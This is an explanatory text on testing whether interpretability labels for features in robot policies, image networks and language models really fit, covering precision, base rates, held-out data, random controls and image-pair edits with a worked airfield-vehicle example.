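A still image often cannot show whether a gripper is about to close or has just opened. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) inspected whole episodes instead, each a recording of one attempt at a task.

The researchers began with a randomly chosen episode and a chart of its 50 to 100 most active features, with each row showing one feature's activity over time, lined up with the camera frames. They looked for short, strong bursts that coincided with something visible, such as a grasp, and for features that stayed on through most of the episode. For each candidate, they then found the ten different episodes in the dataset where it was most active and checked whether its activity followed the same pattern in them. Before labelling a feature as general or as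 memorised (tied to particular scenes), they also looked at further episodes and at how widely it fired across the dataset. They excluded features they found ambiguous.

One feature in the policy π0.5 fired when the robot picked up an object and when it put the object down. It fired in two bursts in tasks with one object and four in tasks with two. This is better evidence for a label than a row of similar pictures, because the number of bursts changes with the number of events.

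Another feature, labeled "pre-grasp alignment", fired when the gripper was directly above its target before a grasp. It also fired after the robot put the object down, if the arm returned to a similar position. The label "gripper directly above an object" seems to fit both cases better. Someone who looked only at the moments when the feature fired most strongly might not have seen a case that distinguished the two labels.

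To estimate how many features people can interpret, Swann and colleagues took 20 features from each of six autoencoders, four fitted to π0.5 and two to OpenVLA. They counted a feature as interpretable if its activity consistently matched an identifiable event or visual state. Of the 120 features, 95 (79%) passed, and the share for a single autoencoder ranged from 70% to 90%. The standard is fairly generous, since a feature that fires only in one recorded scene can pass. The result also depends on how readily the labeller sees a match.

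### What the strongest images leave out

If topic 5 fires on 4,000 images, the twenty that activate it most strongly are 0.5% of the total, and they may be quite unlike the rest. Swann and colleagues describe a feature that was most active when a robot grasped chess pieces in one particular office. It also fired, more weakly, on chess boards in unrelated scenes. Someone who saw only the strongest images could have named the feature after the office.

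A second feature fired most strongly when the gripper pinched thin things such as plate edges and sugar packets, and about half as strongly when it held cans or blocks. Its activity may therefore depend on how far the gripper is open. The label "pinch grasp" describes the strongest activations well but leaves out the possible link to gripper opening.

Weak firings matter for explanations because a rule usually depends on a threshold. The airfield vehicle logs "obstacle" whenever topic 5 exceeds that threshold, even if only barely. If the top twenty images show carts close to the camera but most of the weaker ones show wet tarmac, the label is right about the carts but wrong most of the times a ground worker reads it. Looking at images from the lower bands can reveal signs of this problem, but only a count on new images can show how often the label is wrong.

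### The robot that learned from an orange box

Looking at more images doesn't help much if they all vary in the same way. Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) studied a JetBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*. They replaced the last layer of AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, with two outputs, "obstacle" and "free", and trained the network on 175 images of each kind. The obstacle was an orange box, seen from different angles and distances. The network reached 100% accuracy on the images they used to check it.

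They then surveyed 20 engineering students with at least a year's experience training neural networks. Each student saw the training images and a description of the network, but nobody told them that the goal was to avoid orange obstacles. The students first described in their own words what the network should have learned, then chose from a list of possible concepts. Many guessed that it had learned to tell orange from everything else.

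Sagar and colleagues developed a method called BaTCAVe to check such guesses. To score the concept "dark", they collected dark images and contrasting light ones, and recorded the activity each image produced in one layer of the network. They then used a simple classifier to find a direction v that separated the dark images' activity from the light images'. For each test image, they calculated whether the "obstacle" output would rise if the activity moved slightly along v. The score is the share of test images for which the output would rise.

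Suppose the layer has only two numbers, and for one image the output rises by 2 for each unit of the first and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. If v = (0.6, 0.8), the output changes by 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 per unit of movement along v. The change is positive, so the image counts towards the score. Many slightly different directions may separate the same two sets of images, so BaTCAVe samples several and reports the average score and its spread. If the spread is wide, or if the classifier cannot separate the two sets, an engineer should not rely on the explanation.

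The analysis indicated that the network had learned to distinguish dark objects from light ones, and that it treated the orange box as just another dark object. To check this, the researchers gradually changed the orange object's brightness and watched the network's confidence change.

They also trained a version in which only the last layer could change. In that version, orange became more prominent relative to darkness, as they had wanted. Both versions started from the same network and used the same images, so nobody could have told them apart by looking at the images.

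In these images the obstacle was always orange, fairly dark and box-shaped, so each of those words fitted equally well. When Sagar and colleagues trained networks on a variety of objects, they found that the networks no longer distinguished dark from light.

The case has some weaknesses as evidence about labels. The students were guessing what a whole network had learned from its training images, which isn't quite the same as naming one feature from the images it fires on. The scores for the two concepts are also hard to compare, because "dark" was contrasted with light images and "orange" with images of randomly coloured pixels. And the score measures how often the output would rise, not by how much, so a concept with a tiny effect on every image could score 1. The brightness check is more convincing, but it doesn't show whether colour matters too. Testing a dark blue box and a pale orange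 one would help to separate the effects of brightness and colour.

The paper presents darkness as an explanation that engineers might not think of, but according to its appendix, the survey of the students guided the choice to test colour, darkness and distance. BaTCAVe can score only the concepts that someone gives it. If the researchers had tested only "orange", they could have obtained a score for it and never learned about darkness.

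### How well people recognise a meaningful feature

The students' mistake raises the question of how far to trust people's impressions of a feature. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test of this for topic models of text, called *word intrusion*. A person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth is an intruder that is improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people quickly find "apple" among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. If the topic's words have little in common, people can only guess.

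The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid workers judged each set of words. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong. Someone labelling the topic "politics" would probably have overlooked that word.

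A second test, *topic intrusion*, checked whether topics suited particular documents. Workers saw the title and opening of an article with four topics, three of which the model had assigned to it, and had to pick the one that did not belong. Their choices matched the model's assignments for the article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but often did not for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

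Chang and colleagues also found that the models that best predicted unseen text often had topics that people found less coherent. The correlated topic model generally predicted such text best, but the workers generally found its topics the least coherent. An engineer therefore can't assume that the airfield model with the best statistical fit will be the easiest to label.

The intrusion test is easy to adapt to pictures. Viewers see five strong images for topic 5 and one from another topic, in random order. If eight people choose at random, the chance that five or more pick the intruder is less than 1 in 200. But success shows only that the five images belong together, not what they have in common. Everyone would spot an empty floor among five of the JetBot's pictures of orange boxes, whether they thought the common feature was orange, dark or box.

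Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a more serious problem in the language model BERT. The sentences that most strongly activated a single unit in its final layer could suggest a different clear label for that unit in each collection of text. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and radios out of bags and pockets.

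To see how common this was, they inspected 25 units, 33 random directions in BERT's activity and 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Single units | 80% |
| Random directions | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

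People were clearly not inventing most of the patterns, because they found far fewer in random sentences. But the top sentences for random directions looked just as meaningful as those for BERT's own units, even though nobody had any reason to think that random directions stood for anything. A clear pattern in the top images is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a single meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbours with a common subject. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so those neighbours change with the dataset. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. Some word–unit relationships did hold in all four datasets. The word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the unit's activity in every dataset for 1.9%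 of pairs, compared with 23 to 30% in a single dataset.

The labellers also differed. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25. If the second labeller worked on the airfield topics alone, that person would probably name all eight.

These results come from sentences, but the researchers suggested looking for similar illusions in images. The engineer can check for one by repeating the inspection with images from another airfield or season. If topic 5's strongest images there show puddles and painted markings, the label "obstacle" described only the first collection.

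Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested people directly on vision features, mostly from CLIP, a network that relates images to text. They showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most activated one feature, and asked which grid looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers to each of 1,000 such questions, from 71 people in all.

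The researchers tested whether a formula could replace the viewers. Their score uses a separate vision network to measure how similar each pair of images is, then averages these similarities, giving more weight to images on which the feature is more active. The score matched the majority's choice of grid in 79% of questions. Agreement was about 56%, barely above chance, when the two features had nearly equal scores, and over 90% when the scores were far apart.

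The formula could save an engineer from looking through thousands of incoherent features, but it shouldn't be used to decide which features to name, because it gives higher scores to images that look alike. Close-up pictures of koalas score very high. A good "obstacle" feature would fire on carts, cones and trucks, which don't look much alike, so it would probably score lower than a feature for orange boxes. The viewers were also asked about similarity, so their agreement with the score doesn't show that either the viewers or the formula can find the right word.

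### When a language model writes the label

The autoencoder that Kim and colleagues studied has 16,384 features, too many for people to inspect one at a time. Researchers usually use language models to label features instead. One model, the *explainer*, receives examples on which a feature fires and writes a phrase describing what they have in common. Another, the *scorer*, receives the phrase and a mixture of examples, and predicts which ones the feature fires on. The more often the scorer is right, the higher the label's score. Labeling features of camera images requires models that accept images, but the steps can stay the same.

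The next two studies used features of language models, so their numbers don't carry over to robots. But the faults come from how researchers build the test, so the same kinds could easily occur with images.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined scores stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels. In one common test, the scorer receives short texts with some words or word fragments marked, and decides whether the marked parts fit the label. In genuine examples, the software marks the places where the feature is most active, while in decoys it marks random places. It also happened to mark more places in decoys, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in genuine examples.

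Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and ignores the label and the text. Given the number of marks used on decoys, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on genuine examples and on decoys, so guessing gives 0.5. The language models that had read the labels scored 0.838. On 500 more features, another rule that was not given the number of marks used on decoys scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

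This doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks. When Chen removed the clue, the score of one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, barely moved. Chen also did not show that any published ranking of features or methods was wrong. But it is hard to treat a score of 0.84 as good evidence for a label when a rule that never reads the label scores higher.

Chen recommends reporting the best such rule beside every score. Chen also deliberately gave a scorer the wrong explanations. On texts without the position clues, the scorer's predictions of a feature's activity correlated with the real activity at 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one. That gap is much better evidence that the explanation contributes to the predictions.

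If the software crops the genuine camera images around the patch where topic 5 is strongest but shows the decoys whole, a scorer could tell them apart by the crop alone. The engineer can check for this by giving the scorer topic 3's label with topic 5's images. If "runway" scores about as well as "obstacle", the score isn't useful evidence for either word.

Scores can also miss problems that involve more than one feature. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one feature fired on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another fired on "state". Each label seemed accurate on its own. An expert who read the two sets of examples side by side noticed that the first feature fired on "sta" words except "state", an exception with no basis in meaning. Chanin and colleagues had already identified this kind of gap, called *feature absorption*, which a test of one feature at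 a time is unlikely to reveal. The general feature that stays off for "lion" is another example.

Scores also do not reliably identify noisy features, whose examples share no pattern. One of the study's authors, with help from a language model, classified 233 features to provide a standard for comparison. A procedure using only automatic measures recognised 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained. Three experts, each using software that extended their judgements to features they had not seen, recognised 67 to 87% of the noisy features. They also accepted fewer of the well-explained features, 55 to 75% compared with 84% for the automatic procedure. Individually, the experts' overall results were only slightly better than the automatic procedure's, but combining several experts' judgements widened the gap.

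One of those experts tended to read the machine-written explanations before the examples. For one feature, the summary of these explanations was "missing". The expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanations, but later noticed that the texts expressed it in other words, such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two more judgements in a similar way. The other two experts, who formed their own idea first, showed no such pattern. Three people are too few to establish how common this is, but the engineer can guard against it with little effort by looking at topic 5's images and writing down some labels before opening the one that the model wrote.

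## Testing whether the label fits on new images

After looking at pictures, the engineer has several candidate labels for each topic. To choose between them, the engineer needs *held-out data*, images that nobody used to learn the topics or to suggest the labels. In the airfield example, these are 1,000 images from drives that the engineer set aside. A colleague who can't see the topic values marks every image that shows a runway and every image with an obstacle ahead. The software then computes the topic values for these images, and the engineer counts how often each topic fires on each kind of image.

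### Precision, recall and base rate

The engineer needs three shares:

- *precision* = firings on which the concept is true / all firings
- *recall* = firings on which the concept is true / all images on which the concept is true
- *base rate* = images on which the concept is true / all images

| | Firings | Firings with the label true | Images with the label true | Precision | Recall | Base rate |
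|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 3, "runway" | 500 | 450 | 700 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Topic 5, "obstacle" | 100 | 60 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Topic 3 has the higher precision largely because runways are in view most of the time. If it fired on 500 images at random, about 350 of them would still show a runway, for a precision of 0.70. Its actual precision is only 1.29 times that. An obstacle is five times as likely when topic 5 fires as in an average image, so the connection is real. But "obstacle" is still not a good label, because a ground worker who reads it in the log will find no obstacle four times in ten, and topic 5 stays off for half of the obstacles.

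Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Topic 3 gets 0.75 for "runway". But a useless topic that fires on every image would get 0.82, because its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate, 0.70. An F1 score therefore means little unless researchers compare it with the score a feature could get without following the concept.

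Precision alone also favours labels that are too broad, because "outdoors" is true every time topic 5 fires. Recall alone favours labels that are too narrow. A topic that fires on all vehicles, for example, has perfect recall for "fuel truck". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether scores detect these two errors. One check removes some of the positive labels from a correct concept to imitate a concept that is too narrow. The other adds positive labels to random inputs to imitate one that is too broad. A good score should fall in both checks, but most of the scores the paper compared failed at least one.

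A test based on recall can accept surprisingly weak labels. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) counts a neuron's label as confirmed if at least 80% of the label's target images, found through Google Images, activate the neuron. Of 64 neurons in an image network, 32 passed. One of them, labelled "snowy mountain", responded to 95% of its target images and to 53% of the others. A similar table in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) includes a neuron labelled "car" that responded to every target image and to 66% of the rest. If one image in ten showed a car, the precision of that label would be

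0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.66) ≈ 0.14

The "car" neuron still passed a statistical test for higher activity on the target images (p = 0.006). It is probably more active on cars, with a median of 1.84 compared with 0.81 on the other images, and a higher firing threshold might separate the two groups better. But saying that the neuron is somewhat more active on cars is a much weaker claim than labeling it "car".

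The same formula shows what happens when a label moves to another place. Topic 5 fires on 50% of the images with an obstacle and on 40 of the 880 without one, or 4.5%. At a quiet airfield where only 2% of images contain an obstacle, its precision would be

0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.045) ≈ 0.18

Topic 5 has not changed, but more than four in five of its "obstacle" entries are now false alarms. An engineer who reports precision should therefore also report the base rate and the source of the images.

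Counting frames can make these figures look more certain than they are, because consecutive video frames are not independent. If the feature fires on 100 independent frames and 60 of them show obstacles, a 95% confidence interval for the precision is about 0.50 to 0.69. But if the vehicle waited beside one parked cart for half a minute, that cart could account for many of the 60, and the uncertainty would be larger.

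### A rival label for topic 5

A precision of 0.60 doesn't explain what the other 40 firings have in common. The engineer remembers the small robot whose network seemed, according to BaTCAVe, to treat an orange box as just another dark object, and adds "dark patch" to the candidates. The colleague then sorts the same 1,000 images into four groups:

| Kind of image | Images | Topic 5 fires | Share |
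|---|---|---|---|
| Dark obstacle | 70 | 58 | 83% |
| Pale obstacle | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Shadow without an obstacle | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Anything else | 780 | 5 | 0.6% |

The 70 images with dark obstacles and the 100 with shadows all contain a dark patch. Topic 5 fires on 58 + 35 = 93 of them, so the label "dark patch" has a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 93/170, or 0.55, compared with 0.60 and 0.50 for "obstacle". The precision of "dark patch" is 5.5 times its base rate of 0.17, slightly better than the 5 times for "obstacle".

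The table also shows that most dark obstacles set off topic 5, but almost no pale ones do. The recall of 0.50 for "obstacle" averages over this difference, so it doesn't mean that every obstacle has an even chance of setting off the topic. A worker beside a white van would be relying on a label that white vans hardly ever receive.

"Dark patch" doesn't fully describe topic 5 either, because the topic fires on 83% of dark obstacles but only 35% of shadows. It may respond to sharp edges as well as darkness, so a sensible next test would use images of shadows with hard and soft edges. The label "dark obstacle" has higher recall (0.83) but lower precision (0.58) than "dark patch", and their F1 scores are almost the same (0.68 and 0.69). Precision matters more to someone reading the vehicle's log, who sees the label only when the topic fires, so "dark patch" is the better of the two labels.

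The engineer would have missed this by testing only on overcast days. Without the 100 shadow images, topic 5 would have fired 65 times, 60 of them on obstacles, giving the label "obstacle" a precision of 0.92. Shadows are *hard negatives*, cases where the concept is absent but a rival explanation predicts that the feature will fire. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for a feature's description. They call selected activating examples weak evidence and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

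A random sample of images may contain few hard negatives, so the engineer has to search for them. As with BaTCAVe, the engineer can't test a rival explanation that nobody has thought of.

### Matches that arise by chance

Trying more labels also produces more matches by chance. With eight topics and 50 concepts, the engineer can make 400 comparisons. If each unrelated pair has a 1% chance of looking like a good match, the engineer should expect about four such matches even if no topic follows any concept. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%.

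Testing on a second set of new images removes most of these false matches. Each of the four has a 1% chance of passing again, so on average only 0.04 would remain. But an autoencoder with 16,384 features and the same 50 concepts gives 819,200 comparisons. At the same rate, about 8,200 false matches would pass the first test and about 82 would pass both, so larger sets of features need a stricter standard.

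*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for interpretable neurons in networks that process tables of data, derives a test for such matches. For each concept, it measures how unusual one neuron's match is compared with those of the other neurons. A neuron's selectivity s for a concept is the share of its total unusualness, across all C concepts, that falls on that one. If no neuron prefers any concept, the probability that a particular concept gets a share of at least s is

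(1 − s)^(C − 1)

With 50 concepts, the probability that a particular concept reaches a 10% share by chance is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.0057. But someone searching for a label would pick the concept with the largest share, and the probability that at least one of the 50 reaches 10% could be as high as 50 × 0.0057, or 29%. The formula also assumes that the scores for different concepts are independent, which is doubtful for pairs such as "cart" and "vehicle".

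However, repeating the test on new images does not solve the problem with shadows. Obstacles and dark patches really do occur together at the airfield, so the label "obstacle" would keep a precision of about 0.60 no matter how many sunny images the engineer added.

### A naming rule fixed in advance

To keep people from adjusting the test until a name fits, Ahmed and colleagues wrote down a complete naming rule before they examined any feature of their robot policies:

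1. Fix the list of concepts. Some describe the robot's state, such as "bowl grasped", and others its next action, such as "gripper closing next".
2. Compare each feature with each concept on frames that the researchers did not use to train the autoencoder.
3. Try four firing thresholds: any activity above zero, or activity above 10%, 20% or 30% of the highest value that the feature reached in training.
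4. Accept a concept and a threshold only if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature fires at least 50 times.
5. If several combinations pass, choose the one with the highest recall.
6. Keep the name and threshold fixed, and repeat the test on held-out episodes. The same minimums apply, and the firings must come from at least five episodes, with no episode supplying more than half of them.

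Step 6 matters because the frames in step 2 often come from the same episodes as the training frames. With OpenVLA, for example, the researchers trained on the even-numbered frames and chose names on the odd-numbered ones. A feature that had memorised one scene could easily be given a name based on such near-duplicates, but that name would be much less likely to fit on new episodes.

This rule's numerical minimums would allow the name "dark patch" for topic 5, but not "obstacle". Topic 3 would just qualify as "runway", with a precision of exactly 0.90, which is only 1.29 times the base rate. The rule has no separate requirement about base rates, so if a concept were true on 95% of frames, a feature that fired at random would usually pass. Ahmed and colleagues covered this case with a control that shuffled the concept labels. Shuffling keeps the base rate but breaks any connection between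 the feature and the concept, so chance is enough to explain any name that still passes.

The minimum recall is very low, at 0.05, so a feature can miss 95% of the moments when the bowl is grasped and still be called "bowl grasped". That is acceptable if people use the name only when the feature fires, but they can infer almost nothing about the bowl when it doesn't fire.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied this kind of gap in a language model. They gave a second language model examples on which a feature fired, asked it for ten similar texts and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The new texts did not cause these failures, since people found 79% of the failed texts they judged indistinguishable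 from the feature's examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples. The engineer could run a similar test with new photographs of carts that resemble topic 5's strongest images.

### What survived on held-out episodes

Ahmed and colleagues tested OpenVLA on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They fitted the autoencoder and chose the names using nine tasks, each with 12 starting arrangements. The held-out episodes used eight other arrangements and a tenth task. The simulator supplied the true value of every concept, so nobody had to label frames by eye.

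They applied the same rule to raw coordinates (the individual numbers in a layer's activation), random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of those numbers), individual neurons, and an autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of OpenVLA. At the new starting arrangements, each of the autoencoders for the trained policy kept 15 to 31 features named for actions and 13 to 28 named for states, while the alternatives kept none.

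The advantage was smaller on LingBot-VLA, where the researchers read the network that produces the actions. This table gives the number of concepts with a name that still fit on new images. Ranges cover results from two random starts of the autoencoder, or from coordinates that rise with a concept and coordinates that fall with it.

| | Lifting a pot (of 74) | Pressing a bell (of 74) | Physical robot, stove task |
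|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 37–39 | 16–23 | 14 |
| Raw coordinates | 22–29 | 12–14 | 0 |
| Random directions | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Shuffled labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shuffled labels yielded no names, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the real ones. The comparison with raw coordinates is slightly harder to interpret, because the LingBot-VLA autoencoder had 3,072 features to try against each concept, while the layer had only 768 numbers. Most of the names that raw coordinates yielded were for coming movements, which many directions in such a network already track. For the robot's state while lifting the pot, autoencoder features yielded names for 9 or 10 concepts and raw coordinates for 4.

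The stove column comes from π0.5 on a physical arm, at a single token in the part of the policy that processes images and language. The held-out data was only five attempts per task, and a named feature had to fire in all five. That requirement is strict, but the test was also lenient because every attempt used the same robot and the same fixed camera. In the part of π0.5 that produces actions, the autoencoder sometimes did worse than raw coordinates. At the first step of the calculation, when the input is still noise, it yielded no named concepts, while raw coordinates yielded four on each task.

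For features that follow objects, the researchers also compared the label with a guess based on the image patch's position. If the basket usually stands in the middle of the picture, a feature that seems to follow the basket may only be following that position. In simulation, a feature of π0.5 named for the basket had a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.09 for guessing from the patch's position.

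### When thousands of random directions pass

On the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues counted some concepts separately. These concepts, such as "the hand is open", are true at every action token (a token for part of the coming action) at once. These are the numbers of features or directions that kept a name for such concepts, with the number of different concepts in brackets:

| | Stove task | Cup task |
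|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 61 (22) | 127 (17) |
| Raw coordinates | 942 (23) | 1,144 (22) |
| Random directions | 3,231 (21) | 3,864 (19) |
| Shuffled labels | 0 | 0 |

Thousands of random directions passed the full test, including the requirement of 0.9 precision on held-out attempts. Ahmed and colleagues trace this to one dominant pattern in the activations, which accounts for 34% of the variance and perfectly predicts the command to the hand. A random direction usually overlaps somewhat with a pattern this large, so its value also rises or falls with the hand command.

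The names are accurate in that these directions do fire when the hand is open, but they aren't evidence that the autoencoder has isolated a feature for an open hand. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this, because the directions really are connected to the concept. A report of 61 named features, high precision on new attempts and no matches with shuffled labels would seem convincing, and only the comparison with random directions shows how easy the test was to pass.

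A label can also have high precision across all held-out frames yet be wrong at the moments people most want explained. In some failed attempts at the stove task, features named for holding the lid fired briefly although the hand never grasped it. These false activations were the main cause of confusion in the written diagnoses between failing to pick up the lid and failing to put it down.

### Do trained features beat random ones?

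The result with action tokens raises the wider question of whether the usual tests can tell a trained autoencoder from one with random parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data, so they knew which directions the autoencoders should find. They made each data point by adding together about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. In the more realistic setting, where some directions occurred far more often than others, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, mainly the ones that occurred most often, and the best type recovered 43%.

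Nobody knows the true directions in the language model Gemma 2 2B, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, they could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting values. In the third, the researchers froze the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature fires.

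| Test | Fully trained | Best restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| A written description predicts when the feature fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| The best single feature predicts a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing features edits one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The directions in the slightly movable version had almost no chance of reaching any particular target. In 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a random direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given one is at most e^(−2304 × 0.8² / 2), or about 10⁻³²⁰. Even with 73,728 directions, the probability that any of them is that close remains negligible. If the model's own directions are as arbitrary as this calculation assumes, the restricted autoencoders must have scored well without finding them.

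The researchers suggest the same explanation for the second test in the table as for the 400 comparisons at the airfield. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The results are less damaging to labels than they first appear. A label such as "obstacle" is a claim about when a feature fires. That depends on the encoder, which could still learn in the versions with restricted directions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder's weights instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 on the test of written descriptions. Full training also gave a statistically reliable, though often small, advantage in about two thirds of the comparisons on the other two tests. The researchers present the work as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against autoencoders.

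They also compared pictures that activated trained features in CLIP, an image-and-text network, with pictures that activated features of a completely random autoencoder. Some trained features had clearer themes, but many at the middle layers were ambiguous, and the difference between trained and random features was not always sharp. They inspected the pictures without scoring them, so this is only weak evidence that the problem extends to images.

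A different control trains the autoencoder as usual, but on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the written descriptions of features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models. But features from random models tended to fire on one particular word or word fragment, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers.

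This seems to conflict with the robot results, where an untrained copy of OpenVLA yielded no names. The results may differ because the two studies had different standards for what counts as a name. Heap and colleagues let a language model describe each feature freely, so a feature that fires on a single word can get an accurate description. Ahmed and colleagues named a feature only if it matched a concept on a fixed list about the robot, its task and its next action. Random weights are less likely to separate those concepts.

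An untrained network still keeps some information from its input. Ahmed and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the stove concepts from an untrained copy of π0.5. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the classifiers scored 0.87 in the part that receives the images and joint readings, compared with 0.998 in the trained policy. In the part of the untrained copy that produces actions, they scored 0.51. A label like "dark patch" describes the input so directly that it might fit a feature even in an untrained network. Finding such a feature is therefore poor evidence of what the robot learned in training.

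The airfield engineer can run a simple version of these controls. The software can generate several sets of eight topics with random probabilities over the visual words, and the engineer can search them for the best match to "obstacle" in the same way. If random topics often reach a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50, chance could easily explain topic 5's scores.

### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

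An obstacle and its shadow usually appear together in ordinary images, so it is hard to separate the two. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, dealt with this by making pairs of images that differ in one attribute.

They started with two collections that people had already annotated: bird photographs with attributes such as bill shape and belly pattern, and everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. For each attribute, they searched for the features whose firing best matched the annotations, measured by F1. They allowed up to three features per attribute, since an autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

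An image generator then edited the pictures, either changing one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, or removing one kind of object from a scene. After checking, the researchers kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. People reviewed every scene pair in the final set, but for the birds they mainly reviewed pairs that an automatic check had flagged. A later blind sample suggested that about 10% of the unflagged bird pairs were faulty.

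The score compares the features before and after each edit. Suppose that the features matched to "spotted breast" fire on 10% of the original images and on 70% of the edited ones, a change of +0.6. Those matched to "plain breast" fall from 80% to 40%, a change of −0.4. The score is the change for the added attribute minus the change for the removed one:

0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0

The highest possible score is 2, and features that don't respond to the edits score 0. For the scenes, where the edits only remove objects, the first term is 0.

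Klotz and colleagues checked their measures on untrained autoencoders and on random activity. In both cases, the score from the image pairs dropped almost to zero and the F1 match with the annotations fell clearly, but the similarity formula that Pach and colleagues had tested on viewers barely changed. The F1 match of an untrained autoencoder rose steadily as its number of features increased from 128 to 4,096, because there were more candidates. They therefore subtracted the untrained score from every result.

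A better match with the annotations did not always mean a better response to the edits. For one type of autoencoder on the birds, the match improved as the number of features rose to 2,048, while the score on the image pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, the two measures were nearly unrelated across autoencoders when up to three features could represent a concept, and they moved in opposite directions when only one could. Larger autoencoders seem to have more features that happen to activate alongside an object without responding to the object itself.

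Some labels did not fit all the images that most strongly activated their features. The top four images for the feature matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, one with no visible ball, so "tennis" is a serious alternative label. Features matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, but in three of the top four images the orange was on the underside. None of the top four images for "purple underparts", a rare attribute, showed a bird with purple underparts.

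The annotations contain errors too. One bird with a striped breast lacked that label, so a feature that fired correctly was counted as wrong. The edits also had unintended effects, as features matched to unchanged attributes switched on or off in about 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes.

Researchers want a single score that doesn't require annotations, but the available scores give conflicting results. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares several scores on image autoencoders. One is a prediction test in which a language model serves as both explainer and scorer, working from captions of small image regions. The correlation between predicted and real activity averaged about 0.35 in one setting and fell to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions, so the predictions depended on the captions. The test's results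 did not correlate strongly with the similarity formula, reconstruction quality or the other standard measures. They correlated moderately with people's results in a small survey (0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87), but the survey used only two features and 14 usable images.

At the airfield, the engineer can run this test in a few minutes, making the image pairs with a camera instead of an image generator. The vehicle stands still while a colleague places a dark cone in front of it, swaps it for a pale cone of the same size and shape, then removes the cone and casts a shadow on the same spot. If topic 5 fires for the dark cone and the shadow but not for the pale cone, "obstacle" is the wrong label.

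## Testing whether the robot acts on the feature

Suppose the cone test comes out as the engineer suspected, and topic 5 gets the label "dark patch". The engineer now knows when the topic fires, but the vehicle might still brake because of something else in the same images. To find out, the engineer has to change topic 5 while the vehicle is running and watch how it brakes.

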